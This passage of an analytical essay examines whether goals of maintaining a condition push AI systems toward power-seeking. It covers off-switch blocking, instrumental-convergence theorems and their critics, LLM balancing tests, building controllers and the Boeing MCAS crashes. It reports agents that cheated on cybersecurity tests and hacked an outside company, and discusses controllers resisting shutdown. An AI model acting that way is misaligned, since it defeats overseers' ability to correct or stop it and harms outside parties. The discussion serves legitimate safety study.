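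This is good evidence that shortening the horizon can remove the incentive even with the shortcut still available and the reward still faulty. The tasks were small, though, and the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. The method also depends on the overseer's judgment. If blocking a camera looked like sensible maintenance, an overseer might approve of it, and the incentive would return. A system trained this way also won't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps.

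### How far the theorems generalise

The switch example concerns one goal in one small world, but two groups of researchers have tried to prove that similar incentives arise for a wide range of goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up or produce resources. The agent knows exactly what every action will do, so it can look ahead to the final step and pick a sequence of actions with the best possible final result.

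Their theorems concern a region whose state does not affect the agent's score. They call a course of action there a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces more, as a solar panel does when it generates more energy than was used to make it. They prove that if the extra resources would let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it could get without them, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from the region. An agent that cares somewhat about the region still takes them whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

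Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose people live in a region with four bits, and the agent cares only about the number of 1s in another region, which starts with four 0s. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to change the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits, it can change all four of its 0s to 1s, so it burns them.

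The model is an imperfect fit for upkeep because the agent's score depends only on the final state. A room that was warm for a century and cold at the last step would count as a failure. Thorstad describes the score as a total over all the steps, which would suit a maintenance goal much better, but that isn't how the original paper defines it. Adding a running tally of the hours in range to the state could fix the mismatch. The model also keeps the agent separate from its world, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that it can represent the agent's destruction only crudely.

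Alexander Turner and colleagues deal with shutdown more directly in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and a discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. They define the power of a state *s* as

((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

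Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and the average is over the sets of rewards the agent might have. Power in this sense is how well the agent can do later, on average across those sets of rewards.

If shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, the agent's power there is the average reward of that state. If the agent instead enters a room with two places and can stay in either, it can pick the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two rewards. When the rewards are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's power is 1/2 in shutdown and 2/3 in the room. With nine places to choose from, it is 9/10.

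Turner and colleagues start with any set of rewards, not just ones spread evenly like this, and consider all the ways of rearranging them among the states. They prove that if one state offers at least the same options as another, apart from the labels on the states, then at least as many rearrangements make the first state more powerful as make the second more powerful. They also prove, under some further conditions, that the same comparison holds for the best action. For example, if shutdown and the two places in the room have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, a patient agent will choose the room in four of the six possible arrangements.

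### Thorstad's objections and what survives them

Thorstad thinks these theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems will seize power. One of his objections uses a variation on the model, called Dreamland, in which a large network of states replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move around in this network but never leave, and each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. With a hundred such states, the power of Dreamland in the calculation above is 100/101, much higher than that of the room with two places. If we could predict how agents behave by counting their options, we could stop them resisting shutdown by offering them Dreamland.

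Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it abandons the method of counting, because we can't draw a conclusion from the number of states once we have to ask what an agent values about each one.

Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, most rearrangements of a machine's rewards might favour avoiding shutdown, even if its design and training made such rewards very unlikely. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjecture that for most reward settings, training advanced systems would produce policies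 that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes far beyond what anyone has proved.

The best reply, at least for upkeep, is that we don't need to count goals when we already know the goal. In the switch example, each hour scores 1 if the room is in range and 0 if it isn't. The room goes cold in every state where the controller is off, so having a hundred such states available is worth no more than having one. The incentive to block the switch comes from the goal and the controller's predictions, and Dreamland doesn't remove it.

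This reply narrows the conclusion considerably, to an incentive for a particular kind of controller rather than a tendency among intelligent agents in general. Thorstad's remaining objections also apply to the switch example. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The controller in the example blocks one switch, and does so only because its sole goal is warm hours.

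Suppose we subtract a penalty from the controller's score if it overrides a person. Over 15 hours at 1 per cent an hour, a penalty of a hundredth of an hour is enough to prevent this. Over a year, the penalty has to exceed 8,659 hours. Any fixed penalty fails at some horizon, because the benefit of blocking keeps growing. Thorstad also suggests having agents ignore any action that people would be too likely to judge catastrophic. Such a rule effectively removes the blocking action, and it works at any horizon, provided the system recognises the actions the rule covers.

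The theorem about resources raises a similar question about what designers can control. Thorstad notes that someone has to choose how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and that a high weight would make resources flow into that region instead of out of it. But in the universe of bits, even an agent with a high weight turns the people's bits into 1s, which may not be how the people wanted them. A high weight helps the people only if the agent cares about the right things in their region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the agent probably wouldn't, because human preferences are complicated, but their theorems don't prove this.

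Thorstad offered a test of GPT-4o as evidence that machines might reject harmful ways of reaching a goal. He asked the language model to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan when somebody described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a model does over a long task when nobody asks about its plans.

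According to Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few means remain useful for most goals: preserving options, preserving current aims, and leaving less of the future to chance. Blocking the switch clearly leaves less to chance. But Gallow argues that disempowering people need not preserve an agent's options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

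### A band, and the probability of staying in it

The controller in the switch example tries to maximize the number of hours in range. A thermostat, by contrast, has nothing to improve while the temperature is inside its band. We can give a controller lookahead and still partly preserve this property.

Suppose that blocking the switch now takes no time, and that the chance of someone pressing it is one in a million after each hour. The condition is that the room stays in range for the next ten hours. The probability of success is 99.9991 per cent if the controller leaves the switch alone and 100 per cent if it blocks it, so a controller that maximises this probability blocks the switch. A controller that only has to meet the 95 per cent threshold that Arbital proposed for the broom can leave the switch alone for any horizon up to nearly six years.

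The maximiser still has some doubt left to reduce, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. If each temperature sensor has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that two sensors are both wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that all five are wrong in a set of five is 1 in 10 billion. Each added sensor reduces the doubt but can't remove it. A thermostat relies on its single metal strip and never calculates the chance that the strip is wrong.

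Bostrom allows that a maximiser can stop acting when further action would lose more than it gains. If a controller counts warm hours and each check uses up one of them, a check is worthwhile over a year only if it improves the chance of success in each remaining hour by more than about 1 in 8,759. Over a century, the threshold falls to about 1 in 876,000. A maximiser may therefore do very little if its horizon is short and its precautions use up many warm hours, but it has more reason to keep taking precautions as the horizon lengthens and fewer hours are lost.

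A plan that blocks the switch can still meet the threshold, just as a plan that flooded the workshop could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea of accepting any plan above a threshold to Herbert Simon in 1956. They warn of a more serious case, in which building a second, powerful agent to do the job would also be a reliable way to meet the threshold. A planner needs a further rule for choosing among the acceptable plans, such as preferring the one that changes least. The Mars rover had such a rule for the simplest case. It waited when it had nowhere to go and no condition had failed.

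### Language models and balance

A programmer can write a band directly into a thermostat or a planner. But people usually give a language model its goal in words, and it takes testing to find out whether the model then behaves like a system with a band. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with a set of long-running simulated tasks.

The tasks draw on biology and economics. In the biological ones, the model has to keep quantities near target values, as a body does with temperature or blood sugar, and too much is as bad as too little. The simulation sometimes pushes a quantity away from its target, so the model has to respond to disturbances as well as to the effects of its own earlier actions. In other tasks, more of each quantity is always better, but the model has to keep several of them in balance. The model receives its observations in a simplified format, which leaves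 little else in the task that could cause mistakes.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that earlier worries about unlimited maximisation concerned agents trained by reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether the problem was still relevant, and found that it was. Over long runs, language models occasionally stopped balancing and began increasing a single quantity without limit, even when the task set a target for it and penalised any excess.

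The instructions were of the harmless kind, asking the models to keep a quantity at a target rather than maximise it. Even so, a language model can apparently lose its upper limit during a long run, which a thermostat can't do unless a part breaks. A short test might miss this failure.

The results are weaker evidence about lookahead. A model that drives a number upwards may be planning for a higher total or repeating its previous actions, and the two would look the same in the record. The failures were also occasional, so they show that a band stated in words isn't fully reliable, but not that models generally treat upkeep as a quantity to maximise.

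## What changes when the threats and the actions are open-ended

To block its off switch, the controller needed lookahead, a model that included the switch, and an action that could block it. The example assumed the last two, but in a simple regulator they depend on the hardware. The sensor fixes the threat model, because the device can respond only to threats that the sensor registers. The actuator fixes the action space, which is the set of actions the device can take.

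### "Counter heat loss" and "whatever happens"

Cold nights, open windows and draughty doors all affect a thermostat by cooling its metal strip, so a strip that is too cold is the only threat in its threat model. We could describe its job as "counter heat loss".

"Keep this room at 20 °C whatever happens" sounds like the same job, but it takes in many more threats:

| Threat to the room | What the strip registers | A response that would help |
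|---|---|---|
| A cold night | cooling | more heat |
| A power cut | cooling, but the boiler can't run | a backup supply |
| A worn contact | cooling, but no signal reaches the boiler | a repair |
| An unpaid gas bill | nothing until the supplier cuts off the gas | paying the bill |
| The owner's plan to turn the heating off | nothing until the owner does it | changing the owner's mind, or keeping the owner away from the switch |

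Of the threats on the list, more heat helps only with the cold night. The owner's plan matters most for power-seeking, and it is on the list only because of how we worded the job. Suppose the owner turns the dial down to 15 °C to save money. If the device's job is to counter heat loss, the owner has simply chosen a new set point. But if its job is to keep this room at 20 °C whatever happens, the owner is now a disturbance, like the weather, unless somebody has written in an exception for people's decisions.

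A threat model or an action space is open-ended when nobody has listed its members in advance. Either can be large without being open-ended. The homeostat, for example, had 390,625 settings, all built in by Ashby.

### The law of requisite variety

A regulator that faces more kinds of threat generally needs more kinds of response. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, made this precise with his law of requisite variety. He imagines a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. The disturbance determines the row, and the regulator's response then determines the column.

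The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. If so, a regulator with *c* responses facing *r* disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With 8 disturbances and 2 responses, for example, at least 4 different outcomes remain, whichever responses the regulator chooses.

To get the same outcome in two rows, the regulator has to use a different column each time, because no outcome appears twice in the same column. Two columns can therefore produce any one outcome in at most two rows, so eight rows need at least four outcomes.

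For an example, suppose the worked room has a 3.2 kW heater that has to stay either on or off for the whole day. The room loses 200 watts per degree, so with the heater on it settles 16 degrees warmer than the air outside. There are eight kinds of day:

| Outside | Room with heater off | Room with heater on | Choice closest to 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 °C | 26 °C | 42 °C | 26 °C |
| 22 °C | 22 °C | 38 °C | 22 °C |
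| 18 °C | 18 °C | 34 °C | 18 °C |
| 14 °C | 14 °C | 30 °C | 14 °C |
| 10 °C | 10 °C | 26 °C | 26 °C |
| 6 °C | 6 °C | 22 °C | 22 °C |
| 2 °C | 2 °C | 18 °C | 18 °C |
| −2 °C | −2 °C | 14 °C | 14 °C |

Even with the best choices, the room can still end up at any of four temperatures. Four heat settings could reduce that to two, and eight could reduce it to one. An ordinary thermostat does much better in cold weather with the same two moves because it can switch many times a day, and each pattern of switching counts as a separate response.

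Ashby also measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Eight disturbances amount to 3 bits and two responses to 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby points out that no new device could break the law, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table, not the properties of machines.

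The condition that no outcome repeats within a column often fails in practice, which makes regulation easier. In a thickly insulated house, several kinds of day might lead to the same room temperature without any response. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). When *k* is 2, eight disturbances and two responses may leave as few as two outcomes.

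A regulator must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. Ashby therefore gives a second version of the law, in which a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity to carry information. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. If the gusts, traffic and shoals vary by more than 6.3 bits per second, the crew can't counter them completely. A thermostat's contact is either open or closed, so it carries one bit per reading. Connecting it to a battery, a toolbox and a bank account would not help much, because the thermostat couldn't tell which one to use.

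Broader threats therefore require broader sensing and actions. Under the law, one machine doesn't have to supply them all. In an ordinary house, the people pay the gas bill and call the engineer. A designer can also insulate the walls, or accept that the room will sometimes be cold. But a machine that has to guarantee the temperature by itself, whatever happens, needs some response to people who want to turn it off.

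In this law, variety depends on the number of possible responses, whatever their kind. A heater with a thousand settings has far more variety than one with two, but it is no more able to interfere with its owner. To find out which kinds of breadth matter, we need to look at systems that have some of the ingredients but not others.

### Lookahead with few kinds of action

Predictive controllers for buildings have a model and look ahead, but engineers let them control only the heating or cooling. The usual method is model predictive control. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, tested a version of it in an occupied home. At each step, a controller of this kind does the following:

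1. It reads the current temperatures and the weather forecast.
2. It uses a model of the building to predict the temperatures that would follow from different heating plans.
3. It picks the plan with the lowest energy use, after adding a penalty for any predicted time outside the permitted temperature range.
4. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then starts again with new readings.

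In the home, each step lasted 15 minutes and each plan covered eight hours. The model used the room and floor temperatures, outdoor weather and heating power. The controller could set only how much heat went into the underfloor heating.

Shi and Jones added a budget for discomfort, measured in Kelvin-hours (degrees outside the permitted temperature range multiplied by hours). While the controller is under budget, it gradually widens the range, by up to half a degree in the home. When it exceeds the budget, it narrows the range again. The controller therefore does less when it is succeeding, unlike Bostrom's paperclip agent, which did more checking after it had succeeded.

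Three six-day trials ran between March and May 2026. The budgets allowed the room to be outside its range by an average of 0.06, 0.12 or 0.20 degrees, and the actual averages were about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.11. Mild weather explains why the controller left so much of the largest budget unused. During the May trial, someone opened a window and the temperature briefly dropped. The model included neither windows nor people, so the controller could treat the drop only as unexplained cooling.

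The weather differed too much between trials to compare energy use fairly. In a simulated building, the controller with the strictest budget used 31.9 per cent less energy than the standard controller and reduced discomfort by 36.2 per cent.

Large cooling plants offer more settings to choose from. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane. Every five minutes, their system read 50 measurements and chose a combination of 12 settings and on/off commands. It sampled about 100,000 permitted combinations and used neural networks to predict, for each one, the later energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The system discarded any combination predicted to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy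 use.

Another 59 rules restricted the actions themselves. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system only recommended set points for the plant's existing controllers to follow and returned control to the plant's usual rules when it found no safe action.

In each three-month trial, the new system and the old rules took control on alternate days. The new system used about 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sometimes broke the limits, at comparable rates, partly because some limits were too tight for either to meet. Sensors drifted out of calibration, and the rules occasionally conflicted so badly that they allowed no action.

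Luo and colleagues also found that the networks often ignored the proposed action and predicted from the plant's current state alone. The old rules had rarely varied the settings, so a network could predict the historical records well without learning what a different setting would do. The ordinary measure of accuracy didn't reveal this fault, so the designers needed special tests to catch it. They also excluded one possible action, changing the order in which the chillers start, because they would have had to predict its effects weeks ahead.

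More recent deployments follow the same pattern. Cooling uses 30 to 40 per cent of the energy in a typical data centre, according to Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a controller on stored records instead of letting it experiment on the plant. They report that in 2,000 hours of tests at a working data centre, it cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21 per cent without breaking any limits.

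*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant updated continually from real measurements. The twin tests possible control policies, and human experts check them before use. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, this saved up to 4.09 per cent compared with conventional control. Evidence for such systems is still limited, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that deployments have not kept pace with the algorithms.

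The faults in the home and in the 2022 trials were missed limits and poor predictions, not attempts to keep control. These systems had both a forecast and an endless job, so those two features together are not enough to make a controller resist people. But the systems also had narrow threat models and a narrow range of actions, and the home controller looked only eight hours ahead. Any one of these restrictions might have been enough to prevent resistance, and we can't tell from the systems' good behaviour which mattered.

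### Broad threats and responses without lookahead

The immune system has to deal with bacteria, viruses and parasites that the body has never encountered, without forecasting what they will do. It works a little like the homeostat's random switching, except that it tries millions of possibilities at once and multiplies the ones that work.

White blood cells called B cells and T cells carry receptors, proteins that bind to molecules of a matching shape. As each cell develops, it cuts and joins several gene segments partly at random, so different cells have different receptors. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but this shuffling gives each person many millions of different receptors, most of which will never encounter a molecule they fit.

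When a virus enters the body, a few immune cells happen to have receptors that fit some part of it. If other signals confirm an infection, these cells start to multiply. A cell that divided twice a day would have about a million descendants after ten days, which is why the response to a new infection takes time to build up. The B cells release copies of their receptors as antibodies, which stick to the virus, while some T cells kill infected cells. The B cells' receptor genes also mutate as the cells multiply, and the cells that bind the virus best tend to leave the most descendants.

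Some of the successful cells survive for years, so the response is faster if the same virus returns. The homeostat had no such memory. In Ashby's terms, the immune system meets a great variety of disturbances with a great variety of responses, most of which it prepares in advance. The infection then selects the responses that fit, and no part of the system has to compare possible futures.

The body anticipates some changes. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) describes how daily rhythms adjust the body before conditions change. It also discusses fever, in which an infection raises the body's temperature set point, perhaps because a hotter body is less hospitable to the pathogen. People with a fever shiver and add bedding to reach the higher temperature. Daily rhythms prepare the body for a change and fever changes the target, but neither requires the body to work out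 the results of alternative actions.

Autoimmunity is also a characteristic failure of selection among random receptors. Some receptors fit the body's own tissue. The body destroys or disables many of the cells that carry them, but others escape. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. In multiple sclerosis, they attack the insulation around nerve fibres. Stricter screening could also remove some receptors that the body needs to fight infections.

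The same problem arises after a transplant. A new kidney may be keeping the patient alive, but the immune system attacks it because its cells carry foreign molecules. The attack depends on what the immune receptors bind to, regardless of how losing the kidney would affect the patient.

Doctors restrain the immune system with drugs, which is roughly comparable to switching off a machine. Some patients form antibodies against infliximab, a drug that reduces inflammation in autoimmune disease, and these make it work less well. In effect, the immune system has disabled one of its own restraints, although it might respond in the same way to a harmless foreign protein. A system that responds to a broad range of threats in a broad range of ways can therefore produce something like resistance to shutdown without looking ahead. But immune cells respond only to what their receptors detect, so they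 do nothing to the doctor who prescribes the drug or the factory that makes it.

### Agents with all three ingredients

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. If it has general access to a computer, it can reason in words about what a command would do before running it. It can treat anything it can describe as a threat to its goal, including a person about to stop the program. It can also write new software, send messages and use other computers over a network, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance.

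In August 2026 the research nonprofit METR published a report on OpenAI agents that had reached beyond their test environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, over several days, the agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and that the attack became part of their effort to learn how to exploit the system that marked their answers.

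These agents had a task to complete, not a condition to maintain, so the incident is much closer to the case of the enchanted broom that flooded the workshop. It is evidence that a system with all three ingredients can do serious harm, but not that maintaining a condition caused the harm.

Some of the test problems were impossible, so an agent that kept trying to solve them had no honest way to finish. In this respect the tests resembled endless upkeep, because an impossible achievement goal gives an agent as little reason to stop as a maintenance goal does. This may have made cheating more attractive, although an agent could also have reported that it had failed.

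The attack is also better evidence of the danger of broad actions than of broad threats. The agents broke into another company's systems to learn how to pass a test, not to prevent someone from switching them off. A system that recognises no threat to itself can still cause harm if it has a wide enough range of actions and a harmful one would help it reach its goal.

The table compares these systems with the thermostat and the homeostat. It also includes the language models from the simulated balancing tasks, which had to maintain a condition but could take only a few simple actions.

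| System | Lookahead | Threats it can register | Actions | Job | Observed kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | cold at the strip | heat on or off | upkeep | saturation, misleading sensor |
| Homeostat | no | a magnet outside its limits | 390,625 settings | upkeep | slow search, harmful trials |
| Predictive home heating | eight hours | temperatures and weather | amount of heat | upkeep at low energy use | room briefly outside its range |
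| Predictive cooling plant | a fixed period | measurements of the plant | 12 settings and commands | upkeep at low energy use | broken limits, poor predictions |
| Immune system | no | open-ended | broad, but within the body | upkeep | autoimmunity, attacks on transplants |
| Language models in balancing tasks | unclear | a few simulated quantities | a few simulated adjustments | mostly upkeep | occasional runaway increases |
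| Language-model agents with computer access | yes | open-ended | open-ended | completing tasks | cheating, a hack of an outside company |

None of these systems combines all three ingredients with a condition to maintain, which is the case most important to the argument about upkeep and power-seeking. A direct test would compare similar agents with the same tools on a task that ends and one that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

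The table also doesn't include a planner that can recognize many kinds of threats but take only a few kinds of action. An example would be a heating controller that understands bills, breakdowns and the owner's plans but can only adjust the boiler. The switch example suggests that this controller would be harmless. That might change if it were allowed to send messages, because it could then try to talk the owner out of turning it off.

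The reverse combination, a planner with narrow threats and broad actions, is missing too. Suppose an agent with general computer access has to keep a room warm, and the weather is the only threat in its model. It would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it might still break into a weather service to get a better forecast.

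## Harm done by regulators that do not plan

A thermostat doesn't resist shutdown or gather resources, but a regulator can still do serious damage without planning ahead if it follows its usual rule in a situation its designer did not expect. It can act on a false reading, counteract people's attempts to correct it, accumulate past errors and then overcorrect, or work against another regulator.

### One faulty sensor

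The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It used a sensor near the nose that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. When the sensor reported a large angle and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Like a thermostat, it compared a reading with a threshold and operated one actuator, without forecasting anything.

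On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The official reports are KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash and EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) on the second. In both cases, a sensor wrongly reported a large angle of attack, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

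*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports more than 20 MCAS activations in about six minutes on the Lion Air flight and four on the Ethiopian one. Both counts come from press coverage, but the aviation safety site SKYbrary also gives four in its summary of the Ethiopian investigation, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

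The sensors failed for different reasons. On the Lion Air aeroplane, a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. On the Ethiopian one, according to US accident investigators at the NTSB, an impact, most likely with a bird, broke the vane off the sensor. The NTSB objects that the Ethiopian final report left out its evidence for this, but agrees that the false readings made MCAS push the nose down until the aeroplane hit the ground. The report's probable cause statement, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, also attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands based on a false reading.

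If the sensor had worked, its reading would have fallen as the nose came down, and MCAS would have stopped. The false reading stayed high whatever the aeroplane did, so the feedback loop was broken. A thermostat would fail in the same way if its metal strip stuck in the cold position. In the room with the 5 kW heater, the heater would stay on and the room would heat up until it was 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, reaching 35 °C on a 10 °C day.

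The US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), found three faults in MCAS that made a single bad reading so dangerous:

- It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aeroplane had two.
- The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but when they released the switch, MCAS reset itself and pushed again five seconds later.
- Each push moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from wherever it already was, so the pushes added up. Eventually the pilots could not overcome them with the elevators, the hinged surfaces that they move with the control column.

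Boeing had also made the pushes much larger during the design. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aeroplane was certified, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds, because test pilots had found that the aeroplane handled badly near a stall. An international panel of aviation authorities, JATR (2019), describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. The Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column was too heavy to move after just two unopposed activations, according to press coverage cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

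### Human correction as a disturbance

A regulator can counteract what people do even when all its parts work. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a thermostat is holding a room at 20 °C, which takes 4 kW of heat. Someone who feels cold brings in a 1 kW fan heater. If the main heater kept supplying 4 kW, the room would eventually warm to 25 °C. But the thermostat cuts the main heater's running time from 80 to 60 per cent, which reduces its average output to 3 kW, and the room stays at about 20 °C.

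The thermostat responds the same way whether the extra warmth comes from sunshine or from a person who wants a warmer room. A proportional controller that supplies 5 kW per degree of error would cancel about 96 per cent of the fan heater's effect, and an integral controller would cancel all of it.

This pushback differs from the strategic resistance of the planner that blocked its off switch. The thermostat uses only the heater it already controls, so a person with a stronger heater can overpower it. A 5 kW fan heater would warm the room to 25 °C even with the main heater off. The thermostat also does nothing to protect its switch, and the pushback ends as soon as someone disconnects the thermostat. The person's best option is to turn up the dial, because the thermostat will then work just as readily towards the new temperature.

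The pilots of the 737 MAX had no control for adjusting MCAS. During a flight test in June 2016, a pilot tried to adjust the stabiliser at low speed and MCAS kept undoing the adjustment, though the sensors were apparently working. Notes from a Boeing meeting nine days later recorded that MCAS "would take out whatever trim [stabiliser setting] was input". The attendees agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS acted. They also discussed a false high reading, but decided it didn't require a redesign.

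On the accident flights, the false reading kept MCAS from responding to the pilots' effect on the angle of attack. But their corrections still set off further pushes, because MCAS reset each time they released the switch. A pilot who undid 90 per cent of each 2.5-degree push would still be 2.5 degrees out of trim after ten pushes. A Boeing engineer foresaw this in a 2016 email, writing that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he did not think it was a safety issue.

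### Stored error

Integral windup is the growth of a controller's running total while its actuator is at its limit, and it causes harm after the cold has passed. Suppose the heater in the worked example has an integral controller that raises its demand by 1 kW per hour for each degree of error. On a night at −10 °C, the room has fallen to 15 °C and the demand has reached 5 kW, the most the heater can supply. If the room stays five degrees too cold for eight hours, the demand rises by 40 kW, to 45 kW, but the heater still supplies only 5 kW.

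In the morning the temperature outside rises to 10 °C. The figures below assume that the change is sudden:

| Time after the change | Room | Controller's demand | Heater supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 15 °C | 45 kW | 5 kW |
| 1.4 hours | 20 °C | 48 kW | 5 kW |
| 8 hours | 31 °C | 5 kW | 5 kW |

The room reaches its target in less than an hour and a half, but the heater runs at full power for another six and a half hours. The demand starts to fall only once the room is too hot, and it must fall a long way before the heater turns down. The demand drops well below zero while the room is still hot, so the heater stays off too long and the room cools to about 14 °C. Adding a proportional term of 5 kW per degree would reduce the peak to about 27 °C, which is still seven degrees too hot.

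A controller like this can look fine for years and then fail on the first mild day after a very cold night. The usual remedy is to stop the running total from growing while the heater is at its limit, for example by feeding the gap between the demanded and the actual heat back into the total. The designer has to anticipate that the heater will reach its limit in order to include this remedy.

MCAS had no integral term, but the stabiliser's position acted as a kind of running total, because each push added to the ones before it.

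### Two regulators in one room

Two regulators can each work correctly and still produce a bad result together. Suppose a heater set to 22 °C and a cooler set to 20 °C share a room. When the temperature is between 20 and 22 °C, it is below the heater's setting and above the cooler's, so both run.

If it is 11 °C outside, the room settles at 21 °C, with the heater supplying 5 kW, the cooler removing 3 kW, and the other 2 kW escaping through the walls. In a day, the heater supplies 120 kWh of heat and the cooler removes 72 kWh. The heater alone could have held the room at 21 °C with 48 kWh. Neither device can reach its target, so the waste continues until the weather changes or somebody intervenes.

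Stronger regulation can make the conflict worse. If both devices had adjustable output and integral controllers, each would keep accumulating error and increasing its output until at least one reached its limit. This escalation doesn't require rivalry, because each device corrects for the other's effect as it would for any other disturbance.

Swapping the two set points ends the conflict, because with the heater set to 20 °C and the cooler to 22 °C, neither runs between those temperatures. Testing each device separately can't reveal this fault, because it lies in the relationship between the two settings. The pilots and MCAS had a similar conflict, since the pilots were trying to raise the nose while MCAS was lowering it. No choice of settings could have ended that conflict while the sensor's reading was false.

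### What limits the damage

How much harm a simple regulator can do depends on how powerful its actuator is, how easily people can disconnect the regulator, and how well they can predict what it will do. These limits differed between versions of MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an earlier version on a US Air Force refuelling tanker had tighter limits than the one on the 737 MAX. The FAA describes the changes Boeing made after the crashes.

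| Version of MCAS | Sensors used | Nose-down pushes | How pilots can overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force tanker | at least two | one per activation, with limited power | pull back on the stick, which turns MCAS off |
| 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | one | repeated, up to 2.5 degrees each | switch off the stabiliser's electric motor |
| 737 MAX after the redesign | two | one for each time the angle gets too large | use the elevators, which remain strong enough |

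A weak actuator is the most dependable limit, because it works no matter what goes wrong inside the controller. The heater with the stuck thermostat can't make the room more than 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. But whether that is safe depends on the surroundings. When it is 30 °C outside, the heater could take the room to 55 °C, which would kill someone who couldn't leave. Limiting each action also isn't enough if the actions add up, as they did in MCAS. The redesigned version limits the stabiliser's movement so that the pilots keep enough control with the elevators.

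Disconnecting a regulator works only if people recognise the problem in time and can manage without it. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Crews on the real flights also had to deal with several alarms at once. Disconnection was still possible, since MCAS had also activated on the Lion Air aeroplane's previous flight, which landed safely.

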